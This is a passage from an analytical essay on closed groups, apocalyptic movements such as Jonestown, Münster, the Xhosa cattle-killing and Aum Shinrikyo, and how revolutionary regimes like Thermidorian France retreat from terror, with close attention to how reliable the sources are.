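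Lalich used interviews with former members and relatives, the group's writings and recordings, and earlier research by Robert Balch and David Taylor, who had studied the group since the mid-1970s. The farewell statements are valuable, but the members who made them were speaking to the outside world for the group and had little reason to record second thoughts. Former members already knew how the events they were recalling had ended.

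The theory is hard to test. Lalich concludes that a truly devoted member has no choices except those the group provides. Members left Heaven's Gate throughout its history, but if leaving shows that someone was not truly devoted, no departure can count against the theory. A fair test would measure devotion first and then see who left. Departures also offer a simpler explanation for some of the group's extremism, because the less committed had drifted away over two decades and the people who died were those who remained.

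### Peoples Temple, from California to Jonestown

Peoples Temple was open to the outside world for most of its history. Jim Jones founded it in Indianapolis in the 1950s as a racially mixed church and moved it to California in 1965, where it ran care homes and free clinics and became influential in left-wing politics. According to the entry *Jim Jones, Jonestown, and the Peoples Temple of the Disciples of Christ* in CDAMM, a scholarly dictionary of apocalyptic movements, it had about 5,000 members at its peak. Members who lived communally gave the church their wages. Meetings for mild self-criticism turned into public confessions and beatings.

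In 1977, Jim Jones and about 1,000 followers moved to a settlement in the jungle of Guyana. The press, the tax authorities and the Concerned Relatives, a group of former members and relatives, were investigating his Peoples Temple at the time. Leaders at the settlement censored the mail and kept relatives from visiting. *Affidavit of Deborah Layton Blakey* describes life there. Blakey, who had handled money for the Temple, escaped in May 1978. Jones spoke over the loudspeakers for an average of six hours a day, even while people were trying to sleep. He called disagreement treason and took exhaustion and weight loss as signs of loyalty. Armed guards patrolled the settlement, and Jones claimed to have a spy in the American embassy, so even asking for help seemed dangerous.

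About once a week sirens woke everyone for a "white night", when Jones often told them that mercenaries had surrounded the settlement, and nobody could check whether this was true. In February 1978 the residents queued for a drink that the leaders said was poison, and those who objected had to drink first. After 45 minutes Jones announced that it had been a test of loyalty. Blakey was so worn out by then that she hardly cared whether she lived.

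Congressman Leo Ryan visited on 17 November with journalists and some of the Concerned Relatives, and 16 residents asked to leave with him. The next day Temple gunmen killed Ryan and four others at the nearby airstrip. Jones told the residents that soldiers would soon arrive and that they had no choice but to die. More than 900 people died, most of them from cyanide. About a third were under 18, guards stopped people from leaving, and some victims were injected with the poison, so "mass suicide" is at best a partial description. The sociologist John Hall thinks that most of the dead went more or less willingly but accepts that this will always be open to debate.

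### Can anyone trust the sources?

The Temple recorded itself constantly. According to the Jonestown Institute's *FBI Audiotape Project*, the FBI recovered about 1,000 tapes from the settlement, about 400 of them blank or containing only music. The Temple decided what to record, and the FBI then listened mainly for evidence about Ryan's murder. The tapes can still correct people's memories. Odell Rhodes, a survivor, said in Time's *Cult of Death* that there was no panic and that people looked "as if they were in a trance". But on the recording of the deaths, children cry and Jones pleads with people to stop their "hysterics". That tape also has gaps, because someone kept stopping the recorder.

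Defectors may exaggerate, and Blakey was trying to persuade the American government to act. The Temple's point-by-point reply, *Refutation of Blakey affidavit*, denied nearly everything she said, including that she had ever been financial secretary, and described Jonestown as a participatory democracy. Events supported Blakey (1978), who had already warned in a sworn statement of 12 May of a plan to poison everyone and kill those who refused.

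Visitors to Jonestown learned much less. In August 1977 the American consul spoke alone with a resident whose brother said she had telephoned him asking for help to leave. She told the consul she wanted to stay. He suspected a performance but could not prove it. John and Barbara Moore, whose two daughters belonged to the leadership, were staying at Jonestown when Jones held a white night over Blakey's escape. They did not know it was happening, according to the Jonestown Institute's *Jonestown Community Responds to Blakey Defection*.

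Their third daughter, Rebecca Moore, became a leading historian of the Temple and helps to run the online archive, according to an editor's note to *Taking Sides* (Moore, 2019). A reviewer in City Journal accuses her of favouring the Temple over the defectors who exposed it. Her family's losses may well affect her judgement, but the archive publishes the transcripts alongside the FBI's summaries, so readers can check one against the other.

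### Pressure from outside

*Is the Canon on Jonestown Closed?* (Moore, 2000) reviews a dispute over how much the Temple's opponents contributed to the deaths. Thomas Robbins and Dick Anthony blame mainly internal causes. They argue that an unarmed congressman leaving with a few people who volunteered to go was a small provocation. Hall, Philip Schuyler and Sylvaine Trinh reply that the congressman's visit was the climax of a two-year struggle with the Concerned Relatives. In their view, violence on this scale requires organized opponents, hostile media and state involvement as well as the group's internal features.

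The conflict was real, but Jones's response was already out of proportion. Blakey reports that in September 1977 the Temple threatened that everyone in Jonestown would die that afternoon unless Guyana stalled a custody case over one child. Heaven's Gate had no comparable enemies, and Hall and his co-authors attribute its deaths to a separate, "mystical" path to violence. All five groups they compare ended violently, including Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas, so the comparison can't show how many similar groups come under pressure and harm nobody.

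The Temple's members outside Jonestown provide a rough comparison, because they followed the same leader and doctrine. One of them, Sharon Amos, received the order to die at the Temple's house in Georgetown, the capital, and killed her three children and herself. But nearly all the members in Georgetown and California survived. Living in the settlement evidently made a large difference, though isolation was only part of it. Unlike members elsewhere, those in Jonestown were surrounded by armed guards and had a vat of poison that many of their neighbours were already drinking from.

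### What happened when prophecy failed

Psychologists long relied on *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) to explain how a closed group responds when events prove it wrong. In it, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described the followers of Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that she received messages from aliens. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue the faithful first. When neither came, she wrote down a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, her committed followers then believed more firmly than ever and began to recruit eagerly, which they had shown little interest in doing before. Festinger and his colleagues attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that clashes with the facts.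 Winning converts would ease the discomfort by making the belief seem true.

*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) compares the book with the researchers' recently unsealed notes and rejects nearly all of this. Martin had written down alien instructions to spread the news as early as April 1954. Her follower Charles Laughead, a doctor, sent the prophecy to editors. According to the book, none published it, but a magazine printed it that September. The researchers' notes from before the flood date describe members "working, pounding, and forcing" to win over some visiting teenagers.

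The researchers also influenced what they were studying. The three psychologists and at least five other observers joined a small group, whose members took the arrival of so many newcomers as a sign. One observer invented a prophetic dream about a flood and later faked messages from space. Martin introduced Riecken as "Brother Henry" and thought he was spiritually important. On the night the saucers failed to come, Riecken ridiculed her first explanation and walked out, and she despaired. He then came back and said his doubts were gone. She brightened and wrote the message about the cancelled flood.

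The group soon fell apart. An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no sign of recruiting, and in 1955 Martin told a magazine that she had never really expected a saucer to pick her up. The book counts only 8 of the 33 people who attended meetings in East Lansing, Michigan, as heavily committed, but a year after it was published Festinger wrote that a group of 25 to 30 had believed completely.

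Kelly has strong evidence about the earlier recruiting and Riecken's interference, but weaker evidence about what members privately believed. For their beliefs, he relies partly on the absence of the flood from Martin's later books. He found no record that Laughead or his wife formally recanted, and he accepts that members defended the new message for several days. Members also began calling reporters after the prophecy failed, having turned most of them away before, though Kelly suggests they only wanted to answer the mockery.

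Studies of other groups mostly support Kelly. Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden found no burst of recruiting in a Pentecostal group in 1962, and two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed predictions reduced recruiting. Kelly adds that researchers tend to overestimate how many groups survive a failed prophecy, because the survivors are easier to find. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* notes the irony that, if Kelly is right, Festinger and his colleagues saw their own prediction fail and responded by promoting their theory vigorously. Many laboratory experiments support the theory of cognitive dissonance, so it doesn't depend on this case. But an excuse built into a doctrine evidently doesn't always save it, especially when followers are free to leave.

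### Dense networks

A group can also be closed because its members all know one another. Network density is the proportion of possible ties between people that exist. Ten people form 45 pairs, so if 36 of those pairs are friends, the density is 80%. Bélanger and his colleagues found that obsessive supporters of political movements in Spain, and obsessive Muslims in Pakistan, were more likely to have friends who favoured violence. People with such friends were more willing to use violence themselves. The links between obsession, belonging to a radical group and supporting violence were stronger among people in dense networks.

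Dense networks could make violence more likely because a member hears the same opinions from every friend and would lose all of them by leaving. But some of the association may come from violent people seeking one another out. In experiments by the same team, obsessive people preferred strangers' social media profiles that supported radical action for their cause to profiles that supported peaceful activism. Bélanger's review does not report how large the effects were. Density alone is unlikely to be dangerous, since many villages and amateur choirs are also dense networks.

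### The dispute over "brainwashing"

In *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), the sociologist Eileen Barker tested whether cults brainwash people, as a madman is popularly thought to have done at Jonestown. She studied the Unification Church, which critics accused of brainwashing recruits at residential workshops. Most people were clearly able to resist the workshops. Of about 1,000 people who attended them in the London area in 1979, roughly 90% had no further involvement. About 8% joined for more than a week, and fewer than 4% were still members two years later.

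Some defenders of the idea of brainwashing have redefined it. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki argued in 1998 that brainwashing matters less in recruiting people than in making it painful for existing members to leave. The low recruitment rate that Barker found does not count against that claim, but the number of members who left within two years suggests that the church was not very good at keeping people. The subject's scientific standing has remained poor. In 1987 a board of the American Psychological Association rejected a task force's report on deceptive persuasion because it lacked rigour, but the board said it did not have enough information to take a position.

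The Unification Church recruits Eileen Barker studied could go home, whereas people at Jonestown lived in the jungle under armed guard. Calling both groups brainwashed, or both free, hides the most important difference between them, which is whether they could leave.

Isolation makes mistakes harder to correct. Because they were isolated, Jones's followers couldn't find out whether mercenaries were really in the trees, and they would lose their homes and friends if they left. But isolation doesn't determine what a group will do. The Hutterites share their property and live apart from their neighbours in hundreds of rural colonies in North America, and they have been pacifists for centuries. Their doctrine forbids violence, and they choose their ministers partly by lot, which makes it hard for any prophet to change the doctrine quickly.

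## Millenarian movements and the effect of expecting the end

The Hutterites are Anabaptists, Christians who baptize adults instead of infants. In 1534 other Anabaptists took over the German city of Münster and drove out everyone who refused baptism. They shared their property, as the Hutterites do, but they were armed and expected God to destroy the rest of the world by Easter, which was weeks away.

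Members of a millenarian movement expect the present world to end soon and a perfect one to replace it. The historian Norman Cohn's definition, in *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957), also required that they expect to be saved together, by a miracle, and on earth. CDAMM's *Millenarianism* explains that later scholars dropped the requirement that salvation be on earth. Members of Heaven's Gate, for example, wanted to leave the earth.

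### How a deadline changes a choice

Suppose an act causes a loss of 100 units of value and has a 0.5% chance of securing a good worth 10,000. Its expected gain is 50, which is less than the loss. If the good is worth 100,000, the expected gain is 500, and someone who goes by expected value will act despite a 99.5% chance of failure. Hardly anything could be worth more than a perfect world, so ordinary losses seem tiny in comparison. The utopian argument relies on large stakes in the same way, but it doesn't require a predicted date for the end.

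Large stakes alone are no reason to act today. Suppose a prophecy has a 0.5% chance of being true, and clear evidence either way will arrive next month. Someone who waits has to make the sacrifice the prophecy demands only if it turns out to be true, so waiting is better as long as the evidence arrives before the end does.

| Value of the good | Expected net gain from acting today | Expected net gain from waiting, if the evidence comes in time | Chance of the end coming first that makes acting today better |
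|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −50 | 49.5 | None |
| 100,000 | 400 | 499.5 | About 20% |
| 10,000,000 | 49,900 | 49,999.5 | About 0.2% |

With 100,000 at stake, waiting for evidence makes sense only if the chance of waiting too long is below one in five, and with 10 million at stake, that chance must be below one in 500. So a prophet who announces an enormous stake and a near date gives followers a reason not to look for evidence.

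Expecting the end also weakens the threat of punishment. If a man is 90% sure that the world will end before anyone can put him on trial, a penalty of 1,000 deters him no more than a penalty of 100 that he is sure to face.

Economists have measured how little the future can matter to such believers. Harold Camping, president of the Christian broadcaster Family Radio, announced that the faithful would rise to heaven on 21 May 2011 and that the world would end that October, according to Religioscope's *Apocalypticism experiment finds believers forego economic incentives in their end times beliefs* (2013). *The economics of faith* (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which his followers chose between a small payment at once and a larger one after 21 May. Nearly all of them preferred $5 at once to as much as $500 later. Seventh-day Adventists, who expect Christ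 to return but do not set a date, would wait for a few dollars more. The sample was small, and turning down money harms nobody else, but Camping's followers made this choice even though it lost them money.

Camping's followers were practically certain of the date, so they were not gambling on a tiny chance. The arithmetic applies better to people who seriously doubt a prophecy but go along with it in case it is true.

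### Münster, 1534–35

The preacher Melchior Hoffman expected the New Jerusalem, the holy city of the Book of Revelation, to appear at Strasbourg. Jan Matthys, a baker from Haarlem, became the leader of Hoffman's Dutch followers and abandoned Hoffman's rule against violence. Christianity Today's *Reformation Apocalypticism* (1999) recounts that when Matthys heard that a preacher in Münster was drawing large crowds with similar ideas, he had a vision that the New Jerusalem would be there instead. According to GAMEO's *Münster Anabaptists*, his envoys arrived on 5 January 1534. The Anabaptists took the city hall on 9 February and expelled the unbaptized on 27 February. According to Cohn, they urged believers elsewhere to come to Münster because God would destroy the rest of the earth before Easter.

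The local prince-bishop besieged the city. On Easter Sunday Matthys, apparently confident that God would protect him, led a few men out against the besiegers, who killed him. His death shows the effect of the deadline most clearly, but the regime became harsher after the date had passed. His successor, Jan van Leiden, made himself king, introduced polygamy and executed objectors. He promised that God would rescue the city by Easter 1535 and, when that failed too, said he had meant a spiritual rescue. In June, with the city starving, he beheaded one of his sixteen wives, Elisabeth Wandscherer, who had said that God could not want the people to go hungry while the court lived in luxury. The siege probably explains more of this harshness than the prophecy does, since the bishop's men killed many of those who tried to leave.

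In 1973 the historian Karl-Heinz Kirchhoff used records of confiscated property to show that Münster's Anabaptists came from every level of the city's society. This counts against Cohn's view that such movements appealed mainly to the rootless poor. Most accounts of what the Anabaptists did come from their enemies. The only eyewitness to describe the whole period from inside was Heinrich Gresbeck, a carpenter who helped the besiegers get in and had good reason to play down his own part. Until Mackay translated Gresbeck's own words, readers had to rely on a heavily edited German version.

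### The Taiping Rebellion, 1850–64

Hong Xiuquan, a village teacher in southern China, repeatedly failed the civil service examinations and had visions during an illness in 1837. Some years later he read Christian tracts and concluded that he was Jesus's younger brother and that God had ordered him to rid China of demons. According to his cousin, Hong announced that God would send disasters in 1850 and that only the faithful would survive. Thousands sold their land, put the money into a common treasury and gathered around him. They clashed with local militias and government troops, and in January 1851 Hong proclaimed the Heavenly Kingdom of Great Peace, or Taiping.

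The prophecy helps explain why so many families left home at once, but it does not explain the 13 years of war that followed. In March 1853 the rebels took Nanjing and killed thousands of Manchus, the people of the ruling dynasty, whom they considered demons. By then they believed the heavenly kingdom had already begun, so they were no longer counting down to a date. They also had a state to defend against a government that executed rebels. Estimates usually put the death toll at 20 to 30 million. Many died of hunger and disease, and government troops massacred civilians too.

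The government destroyed most Taiping books, so many of the copies that survive are ones foreigners had taken abroad. Hong's cousin told his story to a missionary he had reason to impress, and officials edited the confessions of captured leaders. Richard Landes describes a more general bias in such records in *Heaven on Earth* (2011), where he calls people who announce the new age "roosters" and people who urge caution "owls". Owls write most of the history after the roosters have turned out to be wrong, and they tend to leave out how many sensible people once believed the roosters. If Landes is right, historians may underestimate how common apocalyptic belief was and therefore exaggerate how often it led to violence.

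### The Xhosa cattle-killing, 1856–57

In April 1856 a girl of about 15 named Nongqawuse, who lived near the eastern border of the Cape Colony, said that strangers had spoken to her by a river. They told her that the dead would rise and bring new cattle and grain, and that the British would disappear. They said the Xhosa first had to destroy their grain, stop planting and kill all their cattle, which witchcraft had polluted. Her uncle Mhlakaza spread the message, and the most senior Xhosa king, Sarhili, supported it.

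The main study, Jeff Peires's history *The Dead Will Arise* (1989), shows how desperate the Xhosa already were. They had lost land in a war with the British that ended in 1853, and a lung disease from Europe was killing their herds. Someone whose cattle would probably die anyway had less to lose by killing them. When the dead did not appear in August 1856, believers blamed the people who had kept their animals. Believers killed many more cattle before the final date, in February 1857. Peires estimates that the Xhosa slaughtered about 400,000 cattle and that 40,000 people starved.

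Each sacrifice made the next one easier to justify. Suppose a man owns ten cattle, worth 10 each, and hopes for a reward worth 100,000 if he kills them all. Before he starts, killing the herd is worthwhile if he thinks the prophecy has more than a 0.1% chance of coming true. After he has killed nine, he has only one left to lose, so anything above 0.01% is enough. His confidence could fall by almost nine-tenths after the first disappointment and he would still have reason to kill the last one.

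The governor, Sir George Grey, used the famine to recruit labourers and settle colonists on Xhosa land. Many Xhosa have long suspected that he also planted the prophecy, but Peires found no evidence of this. The famine is much better documented than what the prophets said and meant. Much of what historians know about Nongqawuse comes from translated statements she made after her capture to colonial officials who wanted proof that the chiefs had plotted a war. Sheila Boniface Davies argued in 2007 that Peires had also trusted weak evidence in identifying Mhlakaza as a former Christian servant.

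### Aum Shinrikyo and the moving date

Shoko Asahara, a nearly blind yoga teacher, founded the group that became Aum Shinrikyo in Tokyo in 1984. He taught that nuclear war would come around 1999 unless 30,000 people gave up their families and property to join his communes. In *Aum Shinrikyo*, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) used interviews with former leaders to study how the group turned to chemical and biological weapons. They report that Aum had only 390 such members at the end of 1989, just over 1% of the target.

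*How the Millennium Comes Violently* (Wessinger, 2000) describes how Asahara moved the date of the war he had prophesied to 1997 and then to 1995. An earlier date helped him recruit and made members more committed. But he also claimed to be infallible, so the war had to happen on time, and his scientists tried to build weapons that would make his prophecy come true.

Aum first killed to protect its secrets and Asahara's reputation, when the war he predicted was still about ten years away. In 1988 a member died by accident during religious training, and the leaders secretly burned his body. Danzig and colleagues report that a friend of the dead man wanted to leave a few months later, and Asahara had him strangled for fear that he would tell the police. In November 1989 members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who was about to expose Asahara's false claims about his own blood, along with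 Sakamoto's wife and baby son. Asahara began to justify killing as a way to rescue the victim from bad karma only after the first murder.

Danzig and colleagues think that Asahara decided in 1989 to hasten the end instead of waiting for it. But first he and 24 followers stood for parliament, and he reasoned that defeat would be a sign from God to go ahead with the destruction. He won 1,783 of about 500,000 votes. A few weeks later he summoned some followers to a remote island to escape a coming disaster, while others fitted out trucks to spray what they thought was botulinum toxin around Tokyo, but nobody fell ill.

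On 20 March 1995, members released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people. They were trying to stop a police raid they expected within days. According to an interview in Tricycle, they had planned to spread far more sarin from a helicopter in November. Police pressure therefore provoked one attack but prevented another that could have been much worse. Danzig and colleagues also found that even occasional or expected police investigations had seriously disrupted the weapons programme.

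Danzig and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their interviews. Each lasted an hour at most, the prison did not allow recording, and the head of Aum's biological programme refused to talk. Several of the men they interviewed had been sentenced to death. Aum's leaders had blamed Asahara in court, while he claimed that they had acted without his knowledge. Japan executed Asahara and twelve of his followers in 2018, so researchers can no longer question them.

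### Why most believers harm nobody

Apocalyptic belief is common. According to a figure cited in the Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *Doomsday Religious Movements* (2002), 35% of Americans think the apocalypse will happen at some point. The report also notes that many groups looked forward to a peaceful new age. Most people who believe in an apocalypse presumably do not expect it in the next few months, so their behavior reveals little about the effect of a deadline.

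The followers of William Miller, a farmer from New York State, are a better test. Tens of thousands of them expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. Some left their crops in the fields, closed their shops or gave away their property. When nothing happened, they wept, went home and faced their neighbours' ridicule. Some later founded the Seventh-day Adventist Church. Their belief was as urgent as the one at Münster, and they made some of the same sacrifices as the Xhosa, but the belief did not lead them to kill anyone or cause a famine.

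Wessinger thinks a group is most likely to become violent if its members feel persecuted and see that they are failing to reach their most important goal. She adds that it matters whether they expect God to bring about the new world or think they must do it themselves. In a later article, *Why Study Millennialism Today?* (Wessinger, 2024), she writes that revolutionary movements have the potential for the most violence. A threat to a leader's authority is another warning sign, and both Asahara and van Leiden had promised things they could not deliver.

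| Movement | Outside pressure | What believers had to do | Threat to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Münster | Siege | Hold the city for God | Failed dates, hunger |
| Taiping | Government attack | Destroy the demons | War and rivals within the movement |
| Xhosa | Lost land, cattle disease | Kill cattle, stop planting | Failed dates |
| Aum | Critics, police | Start the war (from about 1989) | False claims, hidden crimes |
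| Millerites | Mockery, some mobs | Repent and wait | Failed dates |
| Family Radio | Mockery | Warn others and wait | Failed dates |

Failed predictions threatened the leaders of both peaceful movements, the Millerites and Camping's followers, as well as the leaders at Münster and among the Xhosa. The cases differ most clearly in whether believers had a duty to act. Members of the two peaceful movements only had to spread the word and prepare themselves, and they were also under much milder pressure. But these are six famous cases, and historians classify them knowing how each one ended, so the pattern is only suggestive.

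The siege of the Branch Davidians near Waco, Texas, in 1993 shows how outside pressure can affect when a group expects the end. Ten people died when federal agents raided the Davidians' home to search for illegal weapons. The Davidians took the raid as a sign that the final events in Revelation had begun and that the rest of them would soon die as martyrs. According to Wessinger, two Bible scholars argued on the radio that the prophecy allowed for a longer wait. David Koresh, the Davidians' leader, then promised to surrender once he had written down his interpretation of the text. He had finished the first part by 16 April. Three days later the FBI attacked with tanks and tear gas, and 74 people died when the building burned.

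Wessinger believes that Koresh would have kept his promise, but he had broken an earlier one, and a later government inquiry found that the Davidians had started the fires. Wessinger also describes the FBI's gentler approach in 1996 to the Montana Freemen, an armed group that wanted to overthrow the government. That standoff lasted 81 days and ended without a death. The result is encouraging, but Wessinger was one of the FBI's advisers, so she is not a neutral judge, and one success does not show that patience always works. Police were cautious with Aum for years, for example, and the group used that time to make nerve gas.

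### When is urgency justified?

Sometimes there really is no time to wait. In 1996 Botswana's government killed about 320,000 cattle to stop the same lung disease that had infected the Xhosa's herds. The number approached what the Xhosa had slaughtered, and the loss severely hurt families who lived off their cattle.

Botswana's vets could show anyone the infection in a sick animal's lungs. They knew that the disease spread from one animal to another, so they had a clear reason to expect that removing the herds would stop it, and new cases would have shown that the plan had failed. The government compensated the owners, and people had other food. A mistake would have been expensive, but people could have recovered from it.

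The Xhosa faced a real disease too. But they had to take Nongqawuse's word for what the strangers had told her, and they had no independent evidence that killing their cattle would bring their ancestors back. By refusing to plant, they also gave up the food they would need if she was wrong. When the first date passed, her followers concluded that they had not killed enough cattle, so the failure of the prophecy became a reason to obey it more strictly. In a real emergency, people can usually check the danger without relying on the person who announces it, and they treat bad results as evidence against the plan.

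A small chance of doing good is a weaker reason to act if the act might also have the opposite effect. In the earlier example, the act had a 0.5% chance of securing a good worth 100,000. If it also has a 0.4% chance of losing that good, the expected gain falls from 500 to 100, which is only just enough to make up for the sacrifice. When a prophecy rests on one person's visions, nobody can tell which of these two chances is larger.

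Even a real emergency justifies only measures that help to end it. France was at war in 1794, but executing the chemist Antoine Lavoisier did not help it defeat the Austrians.

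## How revolutionary regimes and individuals return to moderation

Lavoisier went to the guillotine in May 1794. Less than three months later the mass executions in Paris stopped, and many of the politicians who stopped them had supported the laws that made them possible. Historians call the fifteen months after Robespierre's fall the Thermidorian reaction, and they use "Thermidor" for similar retreats from extreme policy in other revolutions.

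### Why the Convention turned against the Terror

On 26 June 1794 a French army won the battle of Fleurus, in what is now Belgium, and the danger of an Austrian invasion receded. The victory removed the best excuse for emergency justice, but the Revolutionary Tribunal went on condemning people to death at a high rate for another month.

The deputies also feared for their own lives. Harder (2015) explains in *« Elle n’a pas même épargné ses membres ! »*, a study of purges in the Convention, that one clause of the Prairial law seemed to let the Tribunal try deputies without the Convention's consent. Robespierre had insisted on it. When he later announced a conspiracy without naming everyone involved, he made silence riskier for people who had so far kept quiet.

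Suppose a deputy faces a 10% chance of execution if he stays silent, and certain death if he joins an attack on Robespierre that fails. Joining improves his chance of survival only if the attack is more than 90% likely to succeed. If the risk of staying silent rises to 60%, the attack needs only a better than 40% chance of success. An incomplete list of traitors made silence riskier for many deputies at once, and each deputy who spoke out made success look more likely to the next.

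Jean-Lambert Tallien had a further reason to act. His lover, Theresa Cabarrus, was in prison on Robespierre's orders and seemed close to trial. According to a New York Review of Books essay on Colin Jones's *The Fall of Robespierre*, Tallien spent the early hours of 9 Thermidor asking deputy after deputy for help. Jones thinks Robespierre was planning a purge, but not an immediate one, and that the day was largely a chaotic accident. More than 3,000 armed men gathered at the city hall to defend Robespierre while the Convention was almost unguarded, but their commander held back from a full attack. Most militant Parisians eventually sided with the Convention.

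Jones's main evidence includes nearly 200 reports that Parisian officials wrote for the winning side soon afterwards, when they had good reason to stress their loyalty to it. Even so, his account suggests that the deputies' fear made a revolt likely, but not that it made success likely.

The Convention repealed the Prairial law on 1 August, began releasing prisoners and dismissed many of its agents in the provinces. Courts now had to find criminal intent before convicting anyone of a political crime. In November the Convention closed the Jacobin Club in Paris. The change reached some places slowly. *Reliving the Terror*, a study of what victims published afterwards, describes Joseph Emond, a prisoner in Brest who complained three months after "the sublime day of 9 Thermidor" that the same public prosecutor was still tormenting him.

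### Who took the blame

The historian Bronisław Baczko, who had broken with communism in Poland, wrote that ending the Terror "was not an act but a process". Steinberg (2019) quotes him in *The Afterlives of the Terror* and agrees that dismantling the Terror's institutions was the easy part. The deputies also had to explain how a revolution for the rights of man had led to mass executions, and most of them had taken part.

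The Thermidorians began to end the Terror by blaming Robespierre. As Guerra (2024) describes in *Baczko e la Rivoluzione francese*, they spread a rumour, partly to win over hesitant Parisian militiamen, that he had meant to make himself king. Then they portrayed him as a monster, which drew attention away from former associates who were now among his harshest judges. Baczko noticed that the rumour worked because the Terror had taught people to believe in hidden plots.

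This story let hundreds of complicit politicians change course without condemning themselves, but they couldn't confine the blame to the dead. Deputies on mission in the provinces had acted for the Convention, and the Convention claimed to act for the people. A review of Steinberg's book in Berfrois quotes him asking how anyone could punish these officials without implicating everyone above them. The Convention tried Jean-Baptiste Carrier, who had overseen mass drownings of prisoners at Nantes, and the Tribunal's prosecutor, Antoine Fouquier-Tinville. Both went to the guillotine. *Loris Chavanette, Quatre-vingt-quinze* (Brown, 2018), a review of a book about 1795, describes these as show trials and says they failed to satisfy the demand for revenge.

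In 1795 mobs in southern France killed several hundred Jacobins and former officials. After hungry Parisians invaded the Convention in May, a military commission condemned six radical deputies to death. Other commissions shot about 750 émigrés who had joined a royalist landing in Brittany.

The Convention also kept purging itself. Harder counts at least 232 purged deputies between 1793 and 1795, almost a third of the membership. Of these, 81 lost their seats after Robespierre's fall. Colleagues called these later victims "tigers" and "drinkers of blood", much as the Jacobins had described their own victims. In the summer of 1795 the deputy Edmond Dubois-Crancé complained that the Convention had persecuted a hundred members before Robespierre's fall and another hundred since, and that people were still asking it to purge itself. The main difference between the two periods was that far fewer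 of the later victims died.

By autumn the backlash was endangering the republic. The Convention released and armed some of the Jacobins it had imprisoned, used the army to crush a royalist rising in Paris, and passed an amnesty that mainly helped Jacobins before it dissolved in October. The amnesty let many guilty men escape justice, but prosecuting them also had drawbacks. The nineteenth-century historian Edgar Quinet thought that putting the Terror on trial had been a second calamity for the republic. People who can stop a campaign of killing also have less reason to do so if they expect to be punished for their part in it.

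The Thermidorians greatly reduced the killing, but they did much less to restore the rule of law and never achieved stability. Napoleon Bonaparte seized power in 1799.

### Do revolutions recover like a fever?

The American historian Crane Brinton thought France's retreat was part of a pattern. In *The Anatomy of Revolution* (1938), he compared the English, American, French and Russian revolutions to a fever. Symptoms appear under the old regime, moderates take power, and extremists push them aside. In the crisis that follows, the government demands virtue and enforces it with terror. Then people tire of the effort, ordinary pleasures return, and the society recovers without becoming what the extremists wanted. Brinton meant the fever as a way to organize the facts, and he admitted that the American Revolution fitted it poorly.

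The idea is plausible because people can't attend political meetings and inform on their neighbours forever. But the theory doesn't specify when recovery should come, and Brinton allowed for a relapse or two before it, so almost any sequence of events can fit the theory as long as the violence eventually ends.

A stricter test is whether a retreat from extreme policy lasts once it has begun.

| Retreat | What set it off | Who was in charge afterwards | What followed |
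|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1794 | Deputies' fear, military victory | Robespierre's former colleagues | Reprisals, then Napoleon |
| Russia, 1921 | Revolts and economic collapse | Lenin | Forced collectivization, then mass executions |
| China, 1961 | News of the famine | Mao, with colleagues running the economy | The Cultural Revolution |
| Soviet Union, 1953 | Stalin's death | Stalin's former lieutenants | No return to mass executions |
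| China, 1976 | Mao's death | Mao's opponents within the party, by 1978 | Market reforms |
| Cambodia, 1979 | Vietnamese invasion | A government backed by Vietnam | Years of guerrilla war |

Russia is the most awkward case for Brinton because its apparent return to moderation in the 1920s was followed by extremism at least as dangerous as what came before. In March 1921, after peasant revolts and a mutiny at the Kronstadt naval base, Lenin stopped seizing grain, taxed the peasants instead and allowed private trade. Brown mentions that hardline critics attacked this New Economic Policy as "Thermidorian". A later book that revisits Brinton's comparison, excerpted in Perlego's *Thermidorian Reaction*, dates the Russian Thermidor from 1921 to 1928 or 1929. Stalin then forced the peasants onto collective farms, which led to a famine that killed millions, and Soviet records list about 680,000 executions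 in 1937 and 1938 alone.

The Bolsheviks' retreat of 1921 also did not extend to politics within the party. The party congress that approved the New Economic Policy banned organized factions, which later made it easier for Stalin to defeat his rivals. Moderation in one kind of policy is therefore weak evidence of moderation in another.

In China, the party restored private plots and cut its grain demands once Mao accepted that there was a famine. Early in 1962 the head of state, Liu Shaoqi, told thousands of officials that human error had caused most of the disaster, and Mao accepted some responsibility. But Mao kept his authority, and the quieter period that exhaustion brought after the famine lasted five years at most. In 1966 he launched the Cultural Revolution, in which students and workers attacked officials he accused of betraying socialism. It probably killed more than a million people,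 and Liu died in custody in 1969.

Within a month of Mao's death in September 1976, his successor, Hua Guofeng, had arrested Mao's widow and three of her allies. By the end of 1978 Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had twice purged, was the dominant leader, and families were soon farming for themselves again. In 1981 the party ruled that Mao had made grave mistakes but that his achievements outweighed them. Like the Thermidorians, Mao's successors put most of the blame on a few people and preserved the party's claim to power.

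Iran has moved toward moderation several times since its revolution and has reversed course as often. In July 1988 its leader, Ruhollah Khomeini, accepted a ceasefire after eight years of war with Iraq and compared the decision to drinking poison. That summer the authorities executed thousands of political prisoners. Khomeini died in 1989, and Iranians elected a reformist president, Mohammad Khatami, in 1997. But unelected clerics blocked many of his reforms, and security forces violently suppressed mass protests in 2009 and 2022.

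### Why radical regimes often last

The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way studied 20 regimes that came to power through social revolution. They report that authoritarian regimes born of violent social revolution lasted nearly three times as long, on average, as others (quoted in Democracy Paradox, *Why Social Revolutions Produce Durable Authoritarianism*, 2022).

Levitsky and Way (2022) explain in *Revolution and Dictatorship* that radical policies provoke civil war or foreign attack. This nearly destroys the new regime, but if it survives, it emerges with a united leadership, a strong and loyal army and police, and no organized rivals for potential defectors to join. A regime that compromises early avoids the danger but doesn't develop these defences. Other radical regimes lose the fight and collapse early, as the Hungarian Soviet Republic did within months in 1919 and the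 Khmer Rouge did later.

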